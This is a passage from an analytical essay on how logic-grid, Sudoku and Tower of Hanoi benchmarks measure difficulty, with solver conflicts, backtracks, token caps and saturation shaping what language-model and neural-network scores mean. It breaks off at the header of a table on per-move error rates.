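4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so can't be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so the milk drinker is in house 3. Eric is therefore in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1 or house 3, so he is in house 2 and drinks water, and Peter is in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer can't be in house 1, and the cook is in house 2, so the photographer is in house 3 and the gardener is in house 1. None of these steps requires guessing.

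The ZebraLogic generator first fills a grid at random to serve as the solution, then lists every clue of certain types that is true of that grid. It picks a clue at random and deletes it if a SAT solver confirms that the remaining clues still have only one solution, and it repeats this until it can't delete any more clues. In the example, deleting clue 1 would allow a second solution, with Arnold and the water in house 1 and Peter and the tea in house 2.

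When the generator picks clues to delete, it is more likely to pick simple ones, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3", than indirect ones. This tends to remove the clues that reveal the most about the solution. The finished puzzles have 10.4 clues on average.

### Configurations and conflicts

The first measure of hardness is the size of the search space. With N houses, the values of one attribute can go in N! orders, so a puzzle with M attributes has (N!)^M possible configurations. The example above has (3!)³ = 216. Adding houses usually increases the number faster than adding attributes. A fourth attribute would raise the example's total to 1,296, while a fourth house would raise it to 13,824.

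The second measure is the number of conflicts the solver Z3 encounters on a puzzle. Lin and colleagues averaged this number over 32 runs per puzzle.

The two measures can disagree even on tiny puzzles. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal live in three houses and drink tea, milk and water, with these clues:

1. Ann lives directly left of the tea drinker.
2. Bob lives next to the milk drinker.
3. Bob does not drink tea.

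Ann must be in house 1 or house 2, but no clue directly settles which, and no other value has a definite place yet. If Ann is in house 1, the tea drinker is in house 2. Bob then has to be in house 3, and the milk drinker has to be in house 2, where the tea drinker already is. This is a conflict, so Ann must be in house 2. It follows that Bob is in house 1 with water, Ann has milk, and Cal is in house 3 with tea.

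This puzzle has 36 configurations, a sixth as many as the first one, but a solver can't finish it by forced steps alone. A solver that first tries Ann in house 1 meets one conflict, and one that first tries her in house 2 meets none, so it is useful to average the conflicts over many runs. Conversely, a puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ configurations, but a solver would meet no conflicts if the clues stated where every value belongs.

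Neither measure fully reflects the work of reading the clues. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that irrelevant clues lowered o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on puzzles with four houses and five attributes, although they did not change the search space. o3-mini solved only 42% of the paper's puzzles of this size, compared with 88% of ZebraLogic's large puzzles. The paper attributes the whole gap to the irrelevant clues, but 15 points is only about a third of it, so the two sets of puzzles probably differ in other ways.

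### What the 1,000 puzzles contain

ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles for each of 25 grid sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. Lin and colleagues sorted the sizes into four tiers by number of configurations. The table shows how many puzzles are in each tier and how three models did.

| Tier | Configurations | Grid sizes | Puzzles | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
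| Small | under 10³ | 8 | 320 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ | 7 | 280 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% |
| Large | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 5 | 200 | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% |
| Extra-large | over 10¹⁰ | 5 | 200 | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% |

Weighting o1's results by the size of each tier gives 0.32 × 97.2 + 0.28 × 92.1 + 0.20 × 78.0 + 0.20 × 42.5 = 81.0%, which matches its published score. The next table applies the same calculation to an easier and a harder mix of puzzles.

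| Small / medium / large / extra-large shares | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic: 32 / 28 / 20 / 20 | 81.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| Easier: 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 51.7% |
| Harder: 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 68.5% | 62.4% | 15.9% |

The mix affects the ranking as well as the scores. R1 is slightly ahead on the easier mix, but o1 leads by six points on the harder one. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result, which may explain part of its lead. Three-quarters of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers were on small puzzles. A model that solved every small and medium puzzle and nothing larger would score 60%.

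Each tier mixes grid sizes that differ in difficulty. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) breaks down Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results by grid size. The model solved 62.5% of the puzzles with three houses and three attributes, well below its average for the small tier. It solved only 10% of those with four of each, which are in the medium tier. With 40 puzzles per size, the 62.5% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

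Lin and colleagues report average conflicts by grid size but not how many puzzles need none. However, the clue types show that at least 200 puzzles, a fifth of the benchmark, need no guessing. These are the two-house puzzles, in which each attribute has only two possible arrangements. Each clue either fixes an attribute's arrangement or links two attributes, by putting two values in the same house or in different ones. If no attribute in a linked group were fixed, swapping all the group's values between the houses would give a second solution, but every puzzle has only one. A solver can therefore start from the fixed attributes and follow the links until the grid is full. These puzzles also have at most 64 configurations, and a random guess has a one in four chance of solving the smallest.

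Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, remeasured the original puzzles with Z3. Their four groups, ordered from smallest to largest grids, average 0.3, 8.0, 27.1 and 83.6 conflicts. They say they follow the original tiers, but their average search spaces fit a slightly different split of 240, 280, 240 and 240 puzzles. At most 112 of the 280 puzzles in the second group can average 20 or more conflicts, because any more would raise the group's average above 8.0. The two easier groups must then contain at least 400 puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, and the real number is probably higher.

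### Results from early 2025

Lin and colleagues found that most models struggled on puzzles with more than 20 solver conflicts or more than about ten million possible configurations. They called this the "curse of complexity". Larger models did better mainly on the smaller grids. Llama 3.1 scored 12.8% overall with 8 billion parameters and 32.6% with 405 billion, but neither version solved any extra-large puzzles.

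Larger grids tend to involve more solver conflicts, more configurations and more clues, so this result, like the one for Zhao and colleagues' SAT formulas, is not clear evidence that the search itself caused the models to fail.

When Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o, at least one was correct for 69.1% of all puzzles, compared with 31.7% for a single answer, but for only 7.0% of extra-large puzzles. GPT-4o had no reliable way to pick the correct answer. Choosing the grid out of 32 whose cell values were most common across all the answers raised the overall score to 38.0%, and letting a separate model choose the best answer raised it to 33.9%. A program could find the correct grids by checking them against the clues, but someone would first have to translate the clues into logic, and a solver could then find the solution directly.

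Longer reasoning looked more promising. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 71.4%, compared with 31.7% for GPT-4o, and wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o wrote in its visible answers. Because the two models were trained differently, this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from length alone. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict, but above 30 conflicts its token count stopped growing in proportion to the number of conflicts. Asking GPT-4o to review its answer raised its score to 33.0%, and a second review lowered it to 32.1%.

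### Saturation of the original benchmark

Lin and colleagues thought the decline suggested inherent constraints in the reasoning of the models of the time. A year later, the decline had largely disappeared within the benchmark's range. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu, lists these ZebraLogic scores:

| Model | Score | Lowest possible accuracy on extra-large puzzles |
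|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 97.6% | 88.0% |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 96.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9% | 64.5% |

The last column assumes that the scores cover all 1,000 puzzles and that every mistake was on an extra-large one. GPT-5 made 12 mistakes, so it must have solved at least 188 of the 200 extra-large puzzles. This lower limit is useful because the score is close to 100% and the hardest tier makes up a fifth of the test.

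The original benchmark is therefore close to saturated and can no longer separate the leading models well. The puzzles are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The scores come from grids with at most six houses and six attributes, and they don't measure how the models would do on larger grids or on puzzles of similar size with more conflicts.

### More conflicts on similar grids

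Jeon and colleagues built ZebraLogic-Hard to test models on puzzles with more conflicts. It has 500 puzzles, 125 in each tier. The table compares its average number of conflicts with the original benchmark's and gives three models' accuracy on the new puzzles.

| Tier | Conflicts, original | Conflicts, Hard | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLaDA-8B with Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
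| Small | 0.3 | 6.0 | 76.8% | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| Medium | 8.0 | 19.8 | 84.8% | 74.4% | 99.2% |
| Large | 27.1 | 50.2 | 72.8% | 46.4% | 87.2% |
| Extra-large | 83.6 | 161.4 | 58.4% | 8.0% | 75.2% |
| All | 28.9 | 59.4 | 73.2% | 54.4% | 90.4% |

The extra-large tier gives the fairest comparison between the two benchmarks, because a typical search space there is less than twice as large as in the original, compared with about 13 times as large in the small tier. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 8.0% of the new extra-large puzzles, though its ERNIE score implies at least 64.5% on the original ones. More solver conflicts are a plausible cause of the gap, but the new benchmark also has different clue wording, and its prompt included an instruction to output only a table.

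GPT-5.4 Thinking's results suggest that such details matter. It did worse on small puzzles than on medium ones, though with 125 puzzles in each tier the difference could be chance. It also failed nearly a quarter of the small puzzles, which have fewer than 1,000 configurations, yet scored 58.4% on the largest. It seems unlikely that it failed the small puzzles because it couldn't search well enough. Misread clues or badly formatted answers are more plausible causes.

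The best result came from LLaDA-8B, a small diffusion language model, which can fill in the cells of a grid in any order. Jeon and colleagues trained it on 30,000 puzzles from their own generator and added Blackboard, a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to search further or undo a step. Blackboard raised the model's score from 78.4% to 90.4%. A Llama model of similar size trained on the same puzzles scored 34.6%.

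LLaDA-8B with Blackboard scored 90.4% on ZebraLogic-Hard but 85.6% on the original benchmark, converted to the same format. Weighting the four tiers equally, as ZebraLogic-Hard does, lowers the original benchmark score to 83.1%. The model did worse on the original puzzles even though they were easier for the solver. The gap was widest in the extra-large tier, where it scored 58.5% on the original puzzles and 75.2% on ZebraLogic-Hard. This is probably because ZebraLogic-Hard more closely resembles the model's training puzzles. The 90.4% score is good evidence about new puzzles from the ZebraLogic-Hard generator, but weaker evidence about logic-grid puzzles in general.

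### Puzzles translated for a solver

A model can also just translate the clues and leave the search to a solver. CodeLlama 13B is a much weaker model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* it wrote code for a solver and did better on the harder puzzles than the baselines that reasoned in words, except at one grid size.

In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the model turns each clue into a function call and a solver looks for a grid that satisfies all the clues. A valid puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, the translation is wrong and the system prompts the model to revise it. Many practical problems have several acceptable solutions, so this check would not work for them.

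They also created ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes. The largest grid, eight by ten, has about 10⁴⁶ configurations. The table shows how four small open models did on each benchmark, first alone and then with the solver and a chance to revise.

| Model | ZebraLogic, alone | ZebraLogic, with solver | ZebraExtreme, alone | ZebraExtreme, with solver |
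|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.9% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.5% | 39.4% | 1.3% | 60.3% |
| Magistral Small | 57.2% | 88.3% | 0% | 53.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.9% | 84.7% | 0% | 84.8% |

Another model, Devstral Small 2, reached 97.9% on ZebraLogic with the solver. Skaisgiris and colleagues call this a new record, but GPT-5 had already scored 98.8%.

Devstral's remaining failures had little to do with the size of the search space. Its tier scores imply eight mistakes on small puzzles, one on medium, five on large and seven on extra-large. Of these 21 mistakes, 18 came from the translation, three from converting the solver's output back into a grid, and none from the solver's search. In one two-house puzzle, a cat appeared both as a pet and as an animal, and Devstral chose the wrong meaning.

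Long lists of clues can make a puzzle hard even for a model that uses a solver. A model that translates 99% of clues correctly, with independent errors, would get every clue right in about 90% of ten-clue puzzles but only 67% of 40-clue puzzles. This may partly explain why Devstral's accuracy fell to 60.0% on ZebraExtreme.

### Tier scores under a token cap

The test conditions also partly explain the low scores of the models working alone. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each model to 4,096 output tokens on ZebraLogic. Qwen recommends 16,384 for most uses of its Qwen3-30B Instruct model and reports a score of 90.0%, whereas the model scored 70.9% under the 4,096-token limit.

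Small and medium puzzles make up 60% of the benchmark. Even if the model solved all of them, it would have to solve at least 75% of the large and extra-large puzzles to score 90.0% overall. Under the 4,096-token cap, it solved 55% of the large puzzles and 6.5% of the extra-large ones, an average of about 31%. Other settings may have differed, but the cap is probably the main reason for the gap.

Qwen3-30B Thinking writes much longer answers, and its accuracy under the same token cap was 92.2% on small puzzles, 21.4% on medium ones and zero on the rest. This sharp drop between tiers could come from the model running out of tokens before it gives an answer, as well as from a collapse in reasoning.

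Results with the solver support this explanation. Skaisgiris and colleagues raised the limit to 30,720 tokens for ZebraExtreme, where every puzzle has a larger search space than ZebraLogic's extra-large puzzles. With the solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5% of the extra-large puzzles and 84.8% of ZebraExtreme. Qwen3-30B Thinking also did better on ZebraExtreme. Without the solver, gpt-oss-20b reached the token limit on every ZebraExtreme puzzle before giving an answer, so its score of zero does not show how it would have done with more tokens.

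In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-8B's reasoning step by step with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They found the same kind of failure on ZebraLogic, where the model typically ran out of tokens instead of giving a wrong grid. A tier score counts both as errors, so unless the tester also reports how many answers the limit cut off, the score can't show which puzzles a model would get wrong with enough tokens to finish.

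## Sudoku datasets graded by solver backtracks

Grid size complicated the results on logic-grid puzzles, but every standard Sudoku has the same 81 cells and the same rules, so one puzzle can be harder than another only because of the digits printed at the start, called *givens*. Difficulty still varies enormously, and what a neural network's score shows depends heavily on which puzzles its makers used. The traditional measure of difficulty is the number of givens. Newer work counts how often a solver has to backtrack, which is more informative, though the count depends on the solver and doesn't always match what is hard for a neural network.

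### Puzzles that need no search

Two rules are enough to solve many Sudokus. A *naked single* is an empty cell where only one digit is still possible, such as the last empty cell in a row that already contains 1 to 8. A *hidden single* is a digit that fits in only one cell of a row, column or box, even if that cell could also take other digits. Each placement may create new singles, so a program can repeat the two rules until it fills the grid or gets stuck. If it gets stuck, it has to guess a digit, then backtrack if the guess leaves a cell with no possible digit.

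Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, applied the two rules to 32,000 puzzles with unique solutions, 500 for each number of givens from 17 to 80. The rules alone solved 29,658 (93%). Half of the 32,000 puzzles have at least 49 givens, so the set isn't typical of what people solve for fun, but the result shows that a dataset can easily end up with mostly puzzles that need no search.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) reports that elementary techniques that consider one digit at a time can solve every puzzle in the Sudoku dataset researchers use most, which comes from the website Kaggle. A model with a perfect score on that dataset may have learned only those techniques.

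In 2024 Shah and colleagues deliberately kept only puzzles that simple polynomial-time strategies can solve. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, but as Williams points out, puzzles that can be completed with singles alone can be solved in polynomial time. A high score on a restricted set is good evidence that a model can apply those simple strategies, but no evidence that it can search.

Results can differ sharply between easier and harder puzzles of the same kind. A visual Sudoku dataset associated with SATNet, a 2019 neural network with a satisfiability solver as a trainable layer, shows the givens as pictures of handwritten digits. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of network on the easy puzzles in this dataset. It solved 87.8% of new easy puzzles but at most 18.9% of the hard ones, even when it ran for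 three times as many steps.

### Why the number of givens is a weak measure

Recurrent Relational Networks, a 2018 system that passes messages between related cells, used puzzles with 17 givens, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. Wang and colleagues argue that these puzzles are easier than their many empty cells suggest, because each given has to supply information that the others don't, which tends to open many direct routes to the solution.

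Puzzles with the same number of givens also differ greatly in difficulty. In one of Williams's experiments, a solver needed no iterations of its main numerical procedure for 41 of the 500 puzzles with 17 givens. The median was about 43,000 iterations, and the hardest puzzle took more than 4.3 million.

Average effort does change with the number of givens, much as it does with density in random SAT. In *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos*, Prates and Lamb (2018) generated 100,000 random puzzles for each number of givens by filling an empty grid and erasing random cells. They then counted backtracks for two quite different solvers. The mean peaked at 26 givens for GECODE, a general constraint solver, and at 27 for QQwing, a program built around Sudoku techniques. The peaks were higher and sharper on larger grids of 16 by 16 and 25 by 25.

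These random puzzles always have at least one solution, so the peak in effort cannot mark a change from solvable to unsolvable. Prates and Lamb looked instead at the *backbone*, the empty cells that hold the same digit in every solution. With few givens, a puzzle made by random erasure has many solutions and almost no backbone, and a solver can easily find a solution. With many givens, nearly every empty cell is in the backbone, and a solver can usually fill it using singles. Effort peaks in between, where the backbone's share of empty cells rises steeply.

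The peak is therefore specific to a particular way of making puzzles. A random puzzle with 17 givens is usually easy because it has so many solutions, but a 17-given puzzle in Williams's collection has only one. Two sets of puzzles with the same number of givens can thus differ greatly in hardness.

Prates and Lamb found a similar contrast in puzzles published on the website fed-sudoku.eu. Mean backtracks there also peaked at 27 givens, but the published puzzles were much easier than random ones. The published puzzles cover only part of the possible range of givens, which Prates and Lamb attribute to publishers leaving out puzzles that have several solutions or are too easy. The comparison covers a single website and no machine-learning datasets, but it shows that a puzzle needn't be hard just because it has the number of givens at which mean backtracks peak.

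The number of givens can still matter a lot when it differs between training and testing. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a network on puzzles with at least 31 givens and tested it on puzzles with as few as 17. It solved 66.1% of the test puzzles in a single attempt, compared with 51.7% for AKOrN, an earlier network built from coupled oscillators. Those scores reflect both how unfamiliar the puzzles were and how difficult they were, and the number of givens can't separate the two effects.

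### The composition of Sudoku-Extreme

Wang and colleagues built Sudoku-Extreme to provide harder puzzles and graded them with tdoku, a fast solver that uses logical deduction to reduce the number of guesses. The puzzles average 22 backtracks, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles. Because backtrack counts are whole numbers, an average of 0.45 means that at least 55% of the Sudoku-Bench puzzles need no backtracks.

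Sudoku-Extreme's average of 22 backtracks covers puzzles from both easy and hard sources. Wang and colleagues combined 1,149,158 puzzles from easy sources, including the Kaggle and 17-given collections, with 3,104,157 that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally difficult, and set aside a tenth for testing. If the split preserved these proportions, about 27% of the test puzzles come from the easy sources. If those need no backtracks, the rest average about 30.

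Wang and colleagues used the dataset to test their *hierarchical reasoning model* (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that repeatedly updates an internal state instead of writing out its reasoning. After training on 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles. Some of the test puzzles came from easy sources, and if HRM solved all of those, it solved only about 38% of the others.

Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect accuracy, but only when training on the full set of 3,831,994 puzzles. When they trained on 1,000 puzzles, they made many variants of each by swapping digits and rearranging rows. In a later replication in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) made 1,000 variants of each puzzle, which gave 1,001,000 training examples. The variants add no new logical problems, but they teach the network that the digits are interchangeable.

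Three language models from early 2025, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, solved none of the puzzles. This is weak evidence that language models, especially current ones, can't search. The three models had no special training on Sudoku, and Claude's 8K context left little room to write out a search with dozens of backtracks.

### Failures on nearly finished grids

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested HRM on puzzles far easier than any it had trained on, made by blanking a single row or a single cell of a completed grid. HRM reached the right answer and kept it only about 75% of the time. It never solved some puzzles with just one empty cell, which any solver would fill without backtracking.

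They attribute HRM's failures on nearly finished grids to its training, which used only difficult puzzles and never taught it to leave a finished grid alone. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures disappeared, and the score on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. A test of only hard puzzles would have missed the fault, so a hardness-stratified test should include very easy instances too.

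Ren and Liu also looked at the grid represented by HRM's internal state after each update. On a typical hard puzzle, the error stayed at about the same level for many updates and then suddenly fell to zero. In some failures, the state settled on a wrong grid and stayed there. In one example that they examined closely, the wrong grid had few repeated digits, and moving towards the correct one meant first creating more, so a method that accepts only immediate improvements would get stuck there.

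They concluded that HRM guesses instead of reasoning, and they improved it by giving it more guesses. One method renames the digits to make nine new versions of the puzzle. Another runs ten versions of the network saved at different times during training. Both methods choose the most common answer among the runs that HRM marked as finished. The table shows the results on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Attempts | Original training | Easier copies added |
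|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Saved versions of the network | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The gains are large, but they don't establish that HRM was merely guessing. Ren and Liu argue that extra attempts would matter less to a system that reasoned deliberately. But backtracking solvers also guess, and Gent and Walsh found that renaming the variables of one formula could eliminate a week of search by making the solver's first branch a lucky one. The table does show that HRM was unreliable, because renaming a Sudoku's digits often changed whether HRM solved it, even though the puzzle was logically the same.

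A related network from Etcheverry and colleagues behaves in a way that is closer to search. Each of its cells receives information only from its immediate neighbours on the grid. On one of the hardest puzzles, the network had a nearly valid grid after 60 steps. The grid broke more rules by step 116, and the network reached the solution by step 250. It escaped the kind of trap in which HRM sometimes stayed, but one example can't show how often this happens.

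### Later models and repeated attempts

Several newer networks also update an internal state repeatedly, and most score much higher than HRM in a single attempt. The table gives the Sudoku-Extreme scores reported by Huang and colleagues and by Etcheverry and colleagues.

| Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Reasoning Model | 77.6% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 84.8% | – |
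| Neural cellular automaton | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 86.4% | 99.8% |

The number of attempts ranges from 100 for the Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model to 512 for the cellular automaton. The Equilibrium Reasoner made 128 attempts, each with four times as many updates as its single-attempt run. Lengthening the attempts, without adding more of them, raised its score from 86.4% to 93.0%.

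Repeating the same computation seems essential. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary network with 42 separate layers. It solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones, apparently because it had memorised the training set. A network that applied the same two layers 21 times solved 32.6% of new puzzles with about a twentieth of the parameters.

The score of 99.8% suggests that Sudoku-Extreme is close to saturated, but the exact figure is in some doubt. Huang and colleagues also tested the Equilibrium Reasoner on 2,048 puzzles drawn at random from the same test set. With the same number of attempts and updates, it solved 97.9%. At a rate of 99.8%, it would have failed on about four puzzles, but it failed on about 43, far too many to be due to chance. The two experiments may have used different rules to choose among the attempts.

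These systems choose among their attempts at a Sudoku by majority vote, by the network's confidence or by how fully its internal state has settled. They could instead check each completed grid against the rules and the givens. Because each puzzle has a unique solution, only the correct grid would pass, so a program with this check would never choose a wrong attempt over a correct one. Many practical problems have no such easy check, and for those the single-attempt scores are a better guide.

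### Exceptions to the backtrack ranking

Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme against each puzzle's solver-based rating. The model solved some puzzles with extremely high ratings and failed some with lower ones, so Huang and colleagues concluded that the ratings don't fully predict success. But such exceptions could occur even with a strong overall trend. They don't report accuracy by difficulty band, so it is unclear how much the ratings predict.

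The number of updates a network makes before it stops is another measure of a puzzle's difficulty, but only for that network. With a limit of 1,024 updates and a learned rule for when to stop, the Equilibrium Reasoner solved 95.3% of the random sample using 58.7 updates on average. Most puzzles must therefore have needed few updates, and a minority very many. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM sometimes solved difficult puzzles in only a handful of steps, although a person would need a long series of deductions.

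### How the encoding changes measured difficulty

Difficulty rankings also differ from solver to solver, so the exceptions may not be peculiar to neural networks. Williams wrote each puzzle as two different sets of equations and gave both to the same solver, HiGHS.

The *assignment* version has 729 variables. The variable xᵢⱼₖ is 1 if the cell in row i and column j contains the digit k, and 0 otherwise. Each rule becomes a sum. For example, the digit 7 must appear exactly once in row i, so

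xᵢ₁₇ + xᵢ₂₇ + … + xᵢ₉₇ = 1.

If other givens rule out eight of the nine cells, the equation forces the last variable to be 1, a deduction called a hidden single.

The *cell-value* version has a variable z for the digit in each cell. For any two cells u and v that must differ, it adds a variable y, which is 0 or 1, and two inequalities:

z_u − z_v ≥ 1 − 9y

z_v − z_u ≥ 1 − 9(1 − y).

When y = 0, the first inequality makes z_u the larger digit and the second has no effect. When y = 1, the roles reverse. The two digits therefore can't be equal.

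Solvers like HiGHS begin by allowing fractions, because the resulting problem, a *linear programme*, is much easier. In the cell-value version, the constraints then rule out almost nothing. If y = ½, for example, both right-hand sides equal −3.5, so both cells may contain a 5. Williams proves that with fractions allowed, the empty cells can take any values from 1 to 9, so the solver has to enforce the rules of Sudoku by other means.

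The millions of iterations for puzzles with 17 givens came from this cell-value version. On the assignment version, HiGHS recorded no iterations for any of the 32,000 puzzles. It still simplified the equations first, in a stage called *presolve*, which the iteration count doesn't include. Likewise, a count of zero tdoku backtracks doesn't include the work of deduction.

Renaming the digits can change the effort needed by the cell-value version, because it treats digits as quantities. Williams tried 21 ways of naming the digits in one puzzle with 17 givens, and the number of iterations needed to prove that the solution was unique ranged from 0 to 15,563. HRM is therefore not unusual in being sensitive to renamed digits, since an exact solver can be too. Adding a correct given also increased the effort in some cases, even though it can only remove possibilities.

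Williams compared difficulty rankings on 64 puzzles from a collection that enthusiasts had rated among the hardest. None of the 64 could be solved with singles alone. The table shows how closely different measures of solving effort agreed in ranking the puzzles, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Measurements compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| HiGHS on the assignment version, and the solver CP-SAT | 0.084 |
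| Assignment version, with and without presolve | 0.086 |
| Cell-value version, with and without presolve | 0.096 |
| Cell-value version, with and without extra equations | 0.360 |

Changing one setting of one solver produced an almost unrelated ranking. With only 64 puzzles, the first three results could still be compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. All the puzzles are also very hard, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to lower correlations. The table is therefore a reason not to rank individual hard puzzles by one solver's count, but it doesn't cast doubt on the difference between the Kaggle puzzles and the enthusiasts' hardest ones. Averages over large groups seem much more stable, since the peaks that Prates and Lamb found for two unrelated solvers were only one given apart.

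The backtrack count also depends on whether the solver stops at the first solution or continues searching to rule out a second. A neural network only has to find a solution. Williams notes that tdoku's published benchmark searches for up to two solutions. If Wang and colleagues ran it that way, their counts include work that HRM never had to do. However, searching for a second solution makes the count less dependent on luck. A solver that stops at the first solution may record few backtracks simply by guessing well, while one that must rule out a second has to backtrack from every guess.

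### Difficulty for people

Ranking puzzles by how hard people find them gives yet another ordering. Many newspaper puzzles need no backtracks, so a backtrack count scores them all zero, although some take a person far longer than others. Radek Pelánek's research, which Williams describes, compared measures of difficulty with data on human solving and distinguished the complexity of each logical step from the way the steps depend on one another. If a solver fills in all singles automatically, its backtrack count measures neither.

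Prates and Lamb recorded which techniques random puzzles required. With many givens, singles were nearly always enough. The mix of techniques was least predictable where the backbone grows fastest, and they suggest that this unpredictability makes a puzzle interesting. They didn't time anyone solving the puzzles, so this is a plausible guess.

Wang and colleagues chose the hard part of Sudoku-Extreme from puzzles with a reputation for difficulty among human solvers, then measured its difficulty in solver backtracks. The set is probably robustly hard on average, since its puzzles were selected by one measure and score highly on the other. Using both measures doesn't make either one a reliable way to rank the puzzles within the set.

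### Claims that a backtrack count can support

A positive backtrack count shows that tdoku had to guess because its deductions were not enough. A network that solves many unseen puzzles of this kind must have learned more than the two rules for singles. Lucky guessing is an implausible explanation, because a puzzle with 50 empty cells can be filled in wrongly in far too many ways. Success on Sudoku-Extreme can therefore rule out the possibility that a network learned only those two rules, which a perfect score on the Kaggle puzzles cannot do.

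To support this claim, a tester would have to report the puzzles with no backtracks separately, since they may make up a quarter of the test or more. Grouping the other puzzles into wide bands, such as 1 to 10 and 11 to 100 backtracks, would be safer than ranking them individually, and a second solver could show whether the bands depend on tdoku. At 99.8% accuracy, the Equilibrium Reasoner would fail about 850 of the 422,786 test puzzles, which is few enough to examine directly. Their backtrack counts would show whether its remaining errors are mainly on puzzles that are hard for a solver.

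None of these results extends far beyond Sudoku. The networks in the table were trained only on Sudoku, and Huang and colleagues trained separate networks for mazes. The networks' scores are evidence of how well a specialised network can learn one set of constraints. A language model that solved the same puzzles without such training would be showing a different ability.

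## Tower of Hanoi and river crossing: solution length and hardness

The answer to a planning puzzle is a list of moves, which usually gets longer as the puzzle gets larger, whereas a completed Sudoku always has 81 cells, however hard the puzzle was. A model that fails on a large planning puzzle may have been unable to find a plan, made a mistake while writing it out, or reached its output limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely on such puzzles beyond a certain size, and a dispute followed over which explanation was right.

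### Four puzzles scaled by size

The study used four puzzles, each with a size n that the researchers could increase.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
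| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer count as wrong. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and compared DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, left out answers in the wrong format, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

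On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. For Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which these models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most of their token budget was unused. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a general way of solving such problems.

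### Length, search and slips

Increasing a puzzle's size can change the length of the written solution, the amount of search needed to find it, and the chance of a slip at each step. In Tower of Hanoi, only the length has to change. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction, as if the pegs formed a circle. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who knows this rule can solve the puzzle without search, whether it takes 7 moves or 1,023.

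If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes t moves without an error with probability pᵗ. The table applies this to Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
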